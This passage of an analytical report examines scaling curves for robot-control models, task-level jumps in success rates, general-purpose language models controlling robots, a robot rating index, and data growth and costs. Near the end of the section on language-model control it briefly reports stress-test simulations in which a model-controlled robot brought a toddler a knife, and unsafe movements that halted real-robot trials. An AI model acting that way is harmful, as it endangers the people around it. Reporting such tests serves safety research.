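where F is the failure rate, x is the amount of the input, a is the exponent, and G is the failure rate that would remain however much the input grew. The table gives the median exponents for models that control robots, first for all the fitted curves and then for those with an R² above 0.7.

| Input | Curves | Median exponent | Curves with R² above 0.7 | Median exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
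| Data, all tests | 98 | 0.22 | 86 | 0.27 |
| Data, familiar tests | 15 | 0.38 | 15 | 0.38 |
| Data, unfamiliar tests | 27 | 0.11 | 18 | 0.23 |
| Model size | 24 | 0.18 | 15 | 0.38 |
| Computing power | 24 | 0.10 | 20 | 0.15 |

Halving the failure rate would take about 6 times as much data for familiar tests and about 460 times as much for unfamiliar ones, based on each group's median exponent. The "unfamiliar" group mixes new objects, new places and new tasks because papers call all of them "zero-shot".

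Removing the curves with a low R² shrinks the gap considerably, since 20 times as much data would then be enough for unfamiliar tests. But a task that barely improves tends to have a low R², because there is little improvement for the equation to explain, so the filter probably removes some of the tasks on which scaling helped least. Sartor and Thompson had already excluded about a tenth of all the curves they found because performance got worse with more resources or improved at an accelerating rate, so their exponents can't be used to test whether every task improves.

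A close fit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the curves have only three points, and the equation has three adjustable constants, so it can pass exactly through almost any three falling failure rates. Sartor and Thompson compared the equation with a straight line, which has only two constants, fitted to failure rates against the raw amount of data. A line fitted against the logarithm of the data would have been a harder test of the equation.

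For someone forecasting a new task, the spread matters more than the median. The 98 exponents for data average 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The range within one standard deviation of the average is 0.03 to 0.51, so ten times the data might remove anywhere from 7% to 69% of failures. Some of that spread is noise from short curves and small numbers of trials. The published 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.32 is much narrower because it describes the uncertainty in the average. It also treats the curves as independent, although the survey's 219 data curves came from just 21 papers. All 24 curves for computing power came from a single study of six tasks and four methods.

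Publication bias probably pushes the exponents up. Researchers have more reason to publish a curve that rises than one that stays flat, and combining many papers does not recover the unpublished curves. Sartor and Thompson ask researchers to list the tasks their models fail at.

In a later version of their survey, which covers 327 papers, Sartor and Thompson conclude that robot performance improves faster with scale than language modelling does. The first version already gave ordinary language modelling a much lower exponent (0.07) than robot models. Its summary describes the exponents for robot models and "LLMs in robotics" as closely matched, but the latter are language models that engineers use in robots, for example to plan a sequence of actions.

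The comparison with language is doubtful because language researchers usually plot prediction error, while the robot curves plot failure rates. The exponent can differ greatly between measures of the same models. NVIDIA's exponent was about 0.16 for error on human hands and about 0.3 for its robot's gap to a perfect score. In Dyna's technical report, whose figures gmagazine reproduces, DYNA-2's exponent was only 0.018 for error on held-out human video, 0.071 for error on robot recordings, and about 0.08 for the gap to a perfect score on real robots.

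DYNA-2's errors on robot recordings and human video do not always fall together. When Dyna added 50,000 hours of video without action labels to the same 50,000 hours of labelled video, the error on robot recordings fell by about two-thirds, while the error on human video rose slightly. Judged by the human-video error alone, the extra video would have seemed useless.

### One task can account for the whole gain

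Comparing tasks within a single model avoids most of these problems, because the data, the training and the testers are the same. In Xiaomi's tests on four household jobs, the version of the model with no pretraining on actions failed every attempt at storing shoes but averaged about 35% on the other three jobs. The version with 20,000 hours of pretraining data stored the shoes in 75% of attempts, which was also its average on the other three. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that pretraining data helped most on jobs with a lot of contact between the gripper and the objects.

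The largest Xiaomi model's advantage over the middle one also came from shoes. Success with shoes rose from 75% to 92%, while the average for the other three tasks stayed at about 75%. If each model made only 12 attempts per task, the entire gain from doubling the model's size was two more successful attempts with shoes.

DYNA-2's average also depends on one task. The table shows results for three of the 14 tasks Dyna tested after post-training, along with the overall score.

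| Hours of video | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap | Fetching a drink | All 14 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 58% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 10% | 75% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 40% | 83% | 45% |
| 1 million | 90% | 50% | 83% | 53% |

Performance on fetching a drink levelled off at 100,000 hours, just before key turning began to work at all. The robot learned to untwist the cap from about ten minutes of robot demonstrations, and its performance on that task improved mostly between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. No single exponent describes these three tasks, and no curve fitted to the first three key-turning results would have predicted the fourth.

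The last tenfold increase in video raised the overall score by 8 percentage points. If that score is a simple average of the 14 tasks, and key turning counts as 0% before the increase and 90% after it, then key turning alone contributed more than 6 of the 8 points, and the average for the other 13 tasks rose from about 48% to about 50%. In an earlier section, a power law fitted to the first three overall scores predicted the fourth almost exactly. The same calculation for the other 13 tasks predicts 57%, about 7 points too high. The overall score matched its prediction because key turning improved sharply just as gains on most of the other tasks were slowing.

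The version trained on a million hours of video was the best of the four on 9 of the 14 tasks. If all four were equally good, it would be expected to lead on only three or four. But on some of the other five tasks, the version trained on a tenth as much video did at least as well.

Some accounts of DYNA-2 present a result from one task as a general one. A Dyna press release carried by the Winchester Sun says success on "high-precision manufacturing tasks" rose from 20% to 80–90%, but topicqueue attributes that figure to a single task. A research note quoted in CFi.CN's *Dyna-2验证百万小时定律 具身智能机器人加速落地* (2026) predicts that the results will increase investors' confidence in robots, and that robots for specialised jobs will reach large-scale use first because those jobs demand less generalisation. The results for individual tasks support the more cautious prediction about specialised robots better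 than they support a law for all tasks.

### Familiar skills in new combinations

RoboCasa365, a simulated benchmark with 365 kitchen tasks, tests whether a robot that can perform single skills, such as opening a drawer and picking up a cup, can also combine them, such as by putting the cup in the drawer. Its standard test has 18 single skills, 16 combinations that appear in the training data, and 16 that do not. The table gives Xiaomi's results and those of the five other models that scored above 65% on single skills.

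| Model | Single skills | Combinations in training | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% |
| ABot-M0.6 | 79.4% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| ABot-M0.5 | 75.9% | 38.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 68.6% | 20.1% | 14.9% |
| RLDX-1 | 67.6% | 27.9% | 8.5% |
| WorldDreamer | 66.3% | 26.7% | 9.0% |

Length alone could explain the first drop in Xiaomi's scores. If each skill independently succeeded 80% of the time, two in a row would succeed 64% of the time and three would succeed 51% of the time. The second drop is harder to interpret, because the new combinations may simply be harder tasks. But Xiaomi's model scored more than half as well on the new combinations as on the trained ones, while ABot-M0.6 scored only a sixth as well. Difficulty cannot explain that difference, because both models attempted the same tasks.

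Scores on single skills predict scores on trained combinations better than scores on new ones. Across all ten models that Xiaomi lists, the rank correlation with single skills is 0.95 for trained combinations and 0.72 for new ones, and most of the latter correlation comes from the weak models, which did badly at everything. Among the six models in the table, Qwen-RobotManip had the lowest score on trained combinations but did better than four of the others on new ones. An engineer comparing ABot-M0.6 and Xiaomi's model on single skills would have seen a difference of less than one percentage point.

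These are finished models from different developers, so the comparison doesn't show how performance on new combinations changes with scale. Xiaomi could measure this by running the same benchmark on the versions it pretrained on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of data.

Generalist reports a more hopeful example of combining skills. Its engineers put two separate demonstrations into GEN-1.5's short-term input, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking out money. The robot did both in sequence and produced the movements between them itself. Generalist suggests that users could assemble long jobs from a library of short demonstrations. It gives no success rate for such chains, so they cannot yet be compared with the RoboCasa365 results.

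### The debate on sudden gains

DYNA-2's key turning resembles the "emergent abilities" that language researchers had argued about for years. Wei and colleagues described these in 2022 as abilities that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. For example, models might get almost no three-digit sums right below a certain size, and most of them right above it.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is correct, steady improvement in per-digit accuracy produces a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The curves for arithmetic became smooth when the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. When they used many more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero got a few right.

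Wei objected that the strict score is often the one people care about, since a sum that is nearly right is still wrong. In 2024, Du and colleagues found that even with continuous scores, language models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their prediction error fell below a certain value. All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains some sudden gains, but this evidence suggests it does not explain all of them.

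Robot research is especially prone to the first kind because most robot scores are success rates from a few attempts. Sartor and Thompson found some tasks on which models started at 0% and began to succeed as data or model size grew, but they found no pattern in which tasks these were. Xiaomi's shoe task would be another example.

Dyna's reported success rate with the lockbox key rose from 0% to 90% between versions, but the published accounts don't give the number of attempts. If Dyna made ten with each version, the true rate could have been as high as 31% when none succeeded and as low as 55% when nine did. The improvement is too large to be chance, but it may have been smaller than reported.

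A long chain of steps is not enough to explain the jump in success rate. If the true rate rose from 30% at 100,000 hours of video to 90% at a million, and steps fail independently, the failure rate per step must have fallen about elevenfold. That would require a scaling exponent of about 1, far above any other in Dyna's results.

A tight tolerance is a better explanation. Suppose the key goes in only if the tip is within 1 mm of the right place, and the robot always misses to the same side, by 1.3 mm on average with a standard deviation of 0.15 mm. It would succeed about 2% of the time. If the average miss shrank to 0.8 mm, it would succeed about 91% of the time. If that 38% reduction took ten times the video, the scaling exponent would be 0.21, which is quite ordinary. These numbers are invented, but a smooth, modest improvement can take a robot from almost never turning a key to almost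 always turning it, provided its misses are consistent.

Dyna's measurements on human video are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The share of predictions within a tight distance of the recorded action rose from 1.7% to 2.1%, 2.4% and 2.6% as the amount of video increased. The fitted curve shows a total gain of 51%, compared with a 12% improvement in squared error, so precision improved faster than average error. There was no sudden jump between 100,000 and a million hours. But these figures average over everything people do in 100 hours of video, and very little of that is likely to involve keys.

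Dyna could settle the question by recording how far the key misses the keyhole, in distance and angle, at the moment of contact in every attempt with all four versions. If the miss shrinks steadily from 1,000 hours onwards, the jump comes from the scoring, and Dyna could have forecast it. If the miss stays the same up to 100,000 hours and then drops, the jump reflects a real change in the robot's ability. Dyna would also have to count how often each version picked up the key and reached the lock, because the miss can't be measured in attempts that fail earlier. Versions trained on 200,000 and 500,000 hours would show how steep the rise is, and training each a second time from a different random starting point would show whether the rise depends on that starting point.

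Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, because with enough measures to pick from, they can nearly always find one that rises smoothly. Even a smooth measure helps with forecasting only if engineers know the task's tolerance in advance. They can easily measure 1 mm of play in a lock, but nobody has an equivalent number for packing a bag.

GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts at ten short tasks after a single demonstration. This one-shot learning surprised its developers for a different reason. Generalist had not designed the network or the training for it. In pretraining, the model saw only continuous stretches of recording, so it had never encountered the jump in time between a demonstration and the robot's own situation. Generalist offers two possible explanations, both drawn from research on language models. Physical work may involve bursts of the same actions,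 which would teach a model to use recent examples, or the model may have learned to continue repetitive cycles.

Nobody had forecast the ability, but it seems to have developed gradually. Generalist tested for it only after noticing that the number of training steps the model needed for a new task had fallen from hundreds to tens and eventually to one. After one step on a minute of data, success was 66.5%, not far above the 59% with no steps. Generalist nevertheless writes of "a certain threshold of pretraining" beyond which adapting the model takes almost no further training. It could test for a threshold by running the same ten tasks on versions of GEN-1.5 saved during its eight months of pretraining, but the announcement includes no such comparison. A prediction error curve would not have revealed the ability, because error on held-out recordings does not measure whether a model can learn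 from a demonstration.

### What makes a task difficult

Task length is an unreliable predictor, though it is the most obvious one because a robot has more chances to fail in a longer task. The table compares the success rates of Xiaomi and π0.5 on the five task groups in RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark.

| Group of tasks | π0.5 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps | 14.7% | 23.7% |
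| Fine control | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Changed objects and layouts | 8.2% | 17.0% |
| Remembering earlier events | 4.6% | 6.6% |
| Open-ended instructions | 1.7% | 3.6% |

Both models did best on the tasks with many steps. A long task with easy steps can be easier than a short one with a difficult step. The groups contain different tasks, so this result doesn't mean that length makes a task easier.

Tasks that require precision or contact tend to start with low success rates, and they may improve slowly when a team adds only demonstrations of the task. In *The Curse of Precision*, reducing the clearance around a peg from 10 mm to 4 mm lowered the exponent from 0.72 to 0.19. Better pretraining may help with these tasks. On RoboDojo, Xiaomi's model had more than three times π0.5's success rate on fine control, its largest relative lead in any task group. In the pretraining experiments, the shoe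 and key tasks were the ones that improved late. The two models differ in much more than the amount of pretraining data, so the RoboDojo result alone is weak evidence that pretraining helps.

How much a model's success rate falls in new conditions depends on what has changed. Xiaomi's model made 500 attempts under each condition in VLABench, a benchmark that repeats ten simulated tasks with different changes. It succeeded in 75.6% of attempts under the training conditions, 62.6% with new textures, 55.8% with differently worded instructions, 53.0% with new categories of object, and 48.4% when the instruction required common-sense knowledge.

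A developer's in-house tests can completely hide gains that appear elsewhere. DYNA-2 and Dyna's previous model both met production standards in nearly 100% of in-house tests. At customer sites new to both models, gmagazine reports, DYNA-2 met them 87% of the time and the older model 46%. Operators who had not helped develop either model did the grading.

Some tasks depend on information the policy never receives, and more data cannot supply it. On RoboDojo, Xiaomi's model received no past images and had a 6.6% success rate on memory tasks. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, which has an explicit memory, reached 12.1%, although it did worse than Xiaomi's model in every other task group. A scaling curve for such tasks could stay nearly flat until someone changes the architecture.

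Coverage, or how much of the training data resembles the task, is the most practical predictor because a company can measure it before training. AgiBot's team found a correlation of 0.80 between a skill's coverage and its success rate. But Generalist's experience suggests that coverage is hard to define. After five minutes of demonstrations with a brush, Generalist's GEN-1.5 could use a dustpan to lift a block and tip it into a bowl. Generalist searched descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data, and even the closest matches had little in common with the task.

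None of these studies tests whether length, precision, novelty and coverage together can predict the curve for a task left out of the analysis. Anyone with success rates for 50 tasks at several amounts of data could test this by fitting the relation on 40 tasks and predicting the curves for the other ten.

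## Robot control by general-purpose language models

The curves in the earlier sections describe robots that learn by copying recorded actions. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model that can also process images. Within weeks, researchers found that it could control robots better than most policies trained to do so, at least in simulation. It had not been trained on the test tasks, so its results don't belong on any curve of error against hours of demonstrations.

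### From an instruction to a program

Suppose a robot has to put a red block in a bowl. The language model receives the instruction, camera images and a list of functions it can call, such as one that locates an object and one that moves the gripper to a given point. It writes a short program that finds the block, grasps it and carries it to the bowl. Ordinary control software converts the gripper positions into joint angles. If the next image shows the block still on the table, the model revises the program, perhaps lowering the grasp by a centimetre, and runs it again. *CaP-X* (2026) calls this method Code-as-Policy and presents a framework for testing it. The paper reports that repeated revision with feedback makes control substantially more robust.

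A language model can also choose each movement itself without writing a program, checking new images as it goes, or it can finish its work before the robot starts the task. In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs code on its own) revised its programs on a real robot, requesting demonstrations and using simulation when needed. The team then froze the programs and ran 30 trials of each of eight tasks, with neither a person nor the agent involved.

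Improving an imitation policy usually means recording more demonstrations and retraining it. A general-purpose language model can instead control a robot by writing a program. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) lists three advantages of this approach: engineers can read and edit the program before the robot moves, the model can write another program for a new task without robot-specific data, and a program can call a trained policy for part of the job.

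Demonstrations can still improve how well a general-purpose language model controls a robot. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study covering 12 benchmarks, had the model examine each benchmark's training demonstrations and write itself a package of notes, sample motions, Python functions and recovery procedures, without changing its parameters. The package raised success from 70.8% to 90.8% on four tasks with a simulated humanoid, but it helped less when the test tasks were unlike the demonstrations.

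Physical Intelligence has argued that nobody can program basic physical skills, because people don't consciously understand how they hold a pencil or pick up a knife. Language models partly avoid this problem by trying a movement, looking at the result and correcting it, but they still struggle with contact and precision. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an early test on a real arm in which GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

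In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to split a job into steps (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*), but other software had to produce the movements. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) attributes the weakness of early code-writing systems to poor spatial perception. By early 2026, the CaP-X project's agent performed about as well as π0.5 when objects had moved and better when instructions were reworded, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

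### GPT-6 Astra and trained policies

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark on which Xiaomi's model averaged about 14% across the five task groups. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra above all 40 public policies in the comparison. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 did far worse with the same interface.

Other simulated tests showed larger gaps. *单任务要花36美元成本，OpenAI这机器人路线能走通吗？* (数码选购课, 2026) gives figures from NVIDIA's Astranomy study, which used RoboLab's 120 tasks. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports 800 attempts at RoboMME, a set of tasks that require remembering earlier events. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in the BEHAVIOR household challenge, which scores each attempt from 0 to 1.

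| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, 120 tasks | 74.8% | 51.0% |
| RoboMME, memory tasks | 92.1% | 60.8% |
| BEHAVIOR, 14 of 100 tasks | 0.639 | 0.108 |

The BEHAVIOR comparison exaggerates the language model's general advantage, because the team used the model only on tasks where the team's own trained policy was weak. That policy handled the other 86 tasks alone. The simulation also paused while GPT-6 Astra computed its next move, whereas a real object such as a rolling ball would keep moving.

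Success also depends heavily on how many corrections a benchmark allows. When *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* allowed ten times the usual number of steps on RoboDojo, success roughly tripled to 81.9%, with the largest gains on precision tasks. On real robots, safety rules, mechanical limits and time pressure made it much harder to raise success by adding steps.

### The Robot Intelligence Index

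A company called Playground combines many such benchmarks into a single rating, much as chess federations rate players. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) defines the scale so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark:

odds = 10^((R₁ − R₂)/400)

R₁ and R₂ are the two systems' ratings. A lead of 120 points therefore means odds of about 2 to 1. The baseline is π0, the best system in the index in October 2024, with a rating of about 1,250. As of November 23, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 2,051, which means odds of about 100 to 1 in its favor over π0. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was second. Both are general-purpose language models, and dedicated robot models ranked below them.

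The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months over the full two years, and about every five weeks from September 2026. Dedicated robot models kept improving at roughly the slower, five-month rate.

Both rates depend heavily on the period chosen. In the year to August 2026, the odds rose only 2.4-fold, or a doubling every nine or ten months. The recent growth came in jumps. From GPT-6 Astra's release until early November, the leading model's odds stayed near 20 to 1. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then raised the odds about fivefold in eight days. Those two releases account for roughly three quarters of the rating points gained in three months, so the five-week doubling time reflects them more than steady growth.

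High odds also don't mean a high success rate. If π0 completed 1% of the tasks on every benchmark and a rival completed 5%, the rival would win nearly every comparison but still fail 95% of the time. A more direct measure is the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

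Performance on precision tasks changed most abruptly. It did not measurably improve from August 2025 to August 2026, and then the leader's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months. Extrapolating from that flat year would have predicted almost no improvement. All-or-nothing scoring may have hidden some earlier progress, but the index does not show whether it did or whether ability really rose that suddenly.

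### Coding skill as a predictor

These models often control robots by writing code, and for a while coding tests predicted how well they did it. Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between 21 language models' standing on 13 coding benchmarks and their robot ratings.

The newest leading models scored above the earlier trend. A line fitted to the 13 models released before October 2026 underestimates Claude Fable 5.2's robot rating by 190 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 382, which is equivalent to underestimating GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of winning ninefold. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose only from 79 to 86, but the robot rating rose by 317 points. By contrast, between the Argon and Carbon versions of Google's Gemini 4, the coding percentile rose from 64 to 84, but the robot rating rose by only 70 points.

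Adjusting for general intelligence scores barely changes the result. Playground believes that AI companies have begun training their models specifically to control robots, but acknowledges that public results can't establish the cause. Better spatial perception or a greater tendency to keep checking and correcting would also fit the data. The explanation matters for forecasting because training on robot tasks might produce a single jump in performance, while general improvements in perception could continue with each new model.

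### Other tests of the same models

Playground sells evaluations of robot models and benefits from interest in its index, so tests by others are valuable. The closest confirmation on real hardware comes from XDOF, a robot infrastructure company that ran 16 tasks on two-armed robots, with 30 trials per task. People labelled the grasping errors and collisions. ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. With 480 trials, the margin of error on the second figure is about 4 percentage points. The new model also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

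In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis found the same two leaders with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could carry only its notes and code into the ten scored attempts. The results support the two models' ranking among language models, but the test included no dedicated robot policies. Performance varied widely between tasks. Most of the models could play a melody on a toy piano, but only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

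Whether language models beat robot policies also depends on the task. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) tested four language models on the RoboColiseum benchmark with identical scenes and control software. The models did better than dedicated policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four trailed a policy called Paimon on general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, according to Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. These were October's models, so the result doesn't contradict the November ranking.

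The hardest test so far, Robots' Last Exam, simulates whole jobs, such as making milk tea or working a till. Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) gives the first results. Nine language models each tried 16 jobs once with a simulated two-armed robot, and none completed a single job. With free-floating grippers instead of a robot body, Claude Fable 5.2 completed five jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one.

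Opus 5.5 completed 39 of 80 separate steps when each began from a correct starting point. In a whole job, each step starts from the result of the previous one, which may include badly pressed coffee or a cup slightly out of place. Errors therefore compound for language models as well as for imitation policies, even though language models can look at their mistakes and try again.

Language models can also misread a scene in dangerous ways. Unsafe movements stopped the real-robot trials in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations designed to provoke failures. In 30 of 100 simulations, a robot controlled by Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife.

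### Time and money

The best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, which uses real robots. Each completed task takes roughly 30 minutes and $115 of computing, according to Playground. Those figures seem to include failed attempts, which would put a single attempt at about three minutes and $12. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people but can partly make up for it by working 20 hours a day. Working longer hours would not reduce the computing cost per task.

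Costs vary widely with the task and the set-up. The RoboMME run cost $0.39 per attempt. In NVIDIA's study, the most successful arrangement cost about $36.40 per completed task. A simpler one cost $1.96 per task and succeeded 66.3% of the time, 15 percentage points more than the best robot model. Some work also takes hours, and Sina reports an average of about five hours for each of Claude Fable 5.2's whole jobs.

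A language model can plan a task once and write a fixed program for the robot to run, which avoids most of the expense of planning repeatedly. Robots' Last Exam had GPT-6 Astra write programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. After being debugged in simulation, the programs succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on a real robot, although they still called the model at set points to locate objects.

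Researchers disagree about how much of robot control general-purpose models will take over. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that GPT-6 Astra will take over everything, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board a robot, which needs some way to keep working when its internet connection fails. Trained policies are far ahead at fast, repetitive work. Generalist's GEN-1, for example, folds a box in 12.1 seconds.

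### When another method overtakes the curve

The memory tasks in RoboMME show how a scaling curve can be accurate for one policy and still poorly forecast what robots will be able to do. The best trained policy's success rate rose from 60.8% to 75.5% with nine times as much training data. If the failure rate follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.21, similar to many in the earlier sections. Matching GPT-6 Astra's 92.1% would then take about 200 times as much data as the larger dataset. Two points can't establish a law, and the trained policy had the harder job of controlling joint angles directly. But even if the forecast were perfect for that policy, a company relying on it would have expected to wait for a vast dataset, when a model trained for other purposes could already do the tasks.

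Collecting more demonstrations can sometimes match the gains from language models. In XDOF's tests, the failure rate fell from 80% to 59% in two months. An imitation policy with an exponent of 0.3 would need about 2.8 times as much data for the same proportional reduction, which is realistic for a company that is still collecting data quickly.

The two methods can also be combined. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, having the language model review and adjust π0.5's proposed actions worked substantially better than standalone control, but required a lot of computing. ScaleVLA built a large language model into the policy itself, which helped most when demonstrations were scarce. A robot maker using either combination would have to measure again how success rate changes with the number of demonstrations after changing the language model, since the new model might need far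 fewer demonstrations to reach the same success rate.

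## Turning scaling curves into forecasts

Scaling curves relate performance to data or computing power, not to time. GPT-6 Astra overtook most trained policies within weeks of its release, and no curve of error against hours of demonstrations could have given the date. To predict a date from a scaling curve, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast the data will grow and how much better engineers will get at using it. Modest changes in these estimates can move the predicted date by a decade.

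### From a target to a date

Suppose a company's robot fails 40% of its attempts at household chores in unfamiliar homes, slightly less often than Figure's Helix 2.5. The company has 500,000 hours of recordings, as Generalist did in April 2026, and wants to know when that failure rate will fall to 4%. It can work this out in five steps.

1. Fix the target, including the tasks and conditions. Here it is 96% success at the same chores in new homes.
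2. Work out what prediction error the model needs to reach that success rate.
3. Read off the curve how much data or computing power gives that error.
4. Estimate when the company will have that much.
5. Bring the date forward to allow for better methods, which get the same result from less data.

Converting a success rate into prediction error is the weakest step in the forecast. Nobody has published a formula for it that works for more than one robot design, and small errors compound over a long task. Figure's accurate forecast covered only prediction error, so it doesn't predict when the failure rate will reach 4%. Generalist uses its power law to estimate how much pretraining data a given prediction error requires, which also does not include this step.

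A company can avoid the conversion by fitting its curve directly to failure rates, provided it runs enough trials. If failures fall as a power law with exponent a, cutting them by a factor k takes k^(1/a) times the data. If the supply of data multiplies by g each year, and better methods multiply the value of each hour by m each year, the wait in years is

T = ln k / (a · ln(g·m))

The imaginary company wants to cut failures tenfold, so k is 10. It has to measure the exponent in its own tests because published exponents vary so much. Sartor and Thompson found that data exponents within one standard deviation of the average ranged from 0.03 to 0.51. At 0.51, the cut takes about 91 times the data. At 0.03, it takes more than 10^33 times the data, so the company could never achieve it by adding data alone.

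### How fast the supply grows

In 2022, Google's RT-1 project reported about 130,000 demonstrations, recorded by 13 robots over 17 months. At half a minute each, they would total about 1,100 hours. Three years later, the largest teleoperated dataset was still only about 9,000 hours, or one year, long (Goldberg, 2025, *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*). Datasets then grew much faster because companies stopped relying on robots to record them.

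| Date | Dataset | Recordings | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | RT-1 | Teleoperated robots | About 1,100 |
| August 2025 | Largest that Goldberg knew of | Teleoperated robots | About 9,000 |
| November 2025 | GEN-0 | People with wearable devices | 270,000 |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 | People with wearable devices | Over 500,000 |
| August 2026 | DYNA-2 | Human video | 1 million |

Over the whole period, the largest dataset grew roughly sixfold a year, but most of that growth came from switching to a cheaper kind of recording. Robot recordings alone grew two- to threefold a year, from RT-1's 1,100 hours to the 30,000 that AgiBot used in 2026. In *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI*, Yan expects wearable data to replace teleoperation, citing GEN-1 as the main example. An industry can make that switch only once, so the resulting jump is a poor guide to later growth.

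Generalist's dataset nearly doubled in five months, but a constant rate of collection can explain nearly all of that growth. The company was already adding 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and at that rate the dataset would have reached about 480,000 hours by April. The next doubling would then take about a year, and a hundredfold increase about 95 years. Generalist described its collection as accelerating, but to sustain the fourfold annual growth implied by those five months, it would have to record four times as much data each year as the year before.

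Figure's collection has grown fastest. In August 2026, people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second to its Index app, and by mid-September the company put the rate at about 35 minutes, 腾讯科技 (Tencent Tech) reports. That rate is about 50,000 hours a day, or 2,100 years of video per year, compared with about 59 years per year for Generalist's 10,000 hours a week.

Those are hours uploaded, and the model trains on fewer. Figure's software first rejects recordings that have technical or visual faults or don't show a useful task. Analysts then look for users trying to cheat the filters. The software also discards segments too similar to ones already accepted, and rebalances the rest so that common chores don't crowd out rare ones. Figure has not published what share of the footage it keeps. *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (Vedder, 2026) reports that cleaning one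 large collection of web text reduced it from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, or 12% of its original size. If Figure also kept 12%, it would gain about 6,200 usable hours a day, still four times Generalist's rate.

The imaginary company would progress later than forecast if the usable share of its hours fell over time, but not if that share were low and constant, because the forecast depends on the factor by which usable data grows. Figure's usable share may fall in this way. The more towel-folding videos it has, the more likely a new one is to resemble an old one, so its usable hours may grow more slowly than its uploads.

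### What an hour costs

A teleoperation set-up costs $40,000 or more, according to Y Combinator's launch page for Sensei, which sells robot training data. Sensei benefits from making the usual method look expensive, but labour probably costs more than the robot anyway. The table assumes wages of $20 an hour, a robot that lasts 4,000 hours of recording, and a pair of hand-held grippers that costs $1,000 and lasts 1,000 hours. It also assumes that teleoperators spend half their time recording and gripper users three quarters. Both spend the rest resetting objects and fixing faults.

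| Method | Equipment per recorded hour | Labour per recorded hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | $10 | $40 | $50 |
| Hand-held grippers | $1 | $27 | $28 |
| Video of people's own chores | Close to zero | $6 | $6 |

The $6 is a rough estimate based on the $15 million Figure had paid contributors in the app's first four months. If uploads rose in a straight line from zero to 43,000 hours a day over that period, they totalled about 2.6 million hours, or about $6 an hour. Uploads probably grew slowly at first and then quickly, which would make the total smaller and the price per hour higher. Usable hours also cost more than uploaded hours.

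At $28 an hour, a hundredfold increase on GEN-1's dataset would cost about $1.4 billion, and a 10,000-fold increase about $140 billion. The investment firm Bessemer expects the whole industry to spend more than $3 billion on robot data over two years, including simulation. A rich company could therefore afford a hundredfold increase, but a 10,000-fold increase would require much cheaper recordings. Bessemer also estimates that only about 300,000 hours of robot manipulation data exist worldwide. This estimate can be right only if it defines such data narrowly, since Generalist alone had more than 500,000 hours from wearable devices by April 2026.

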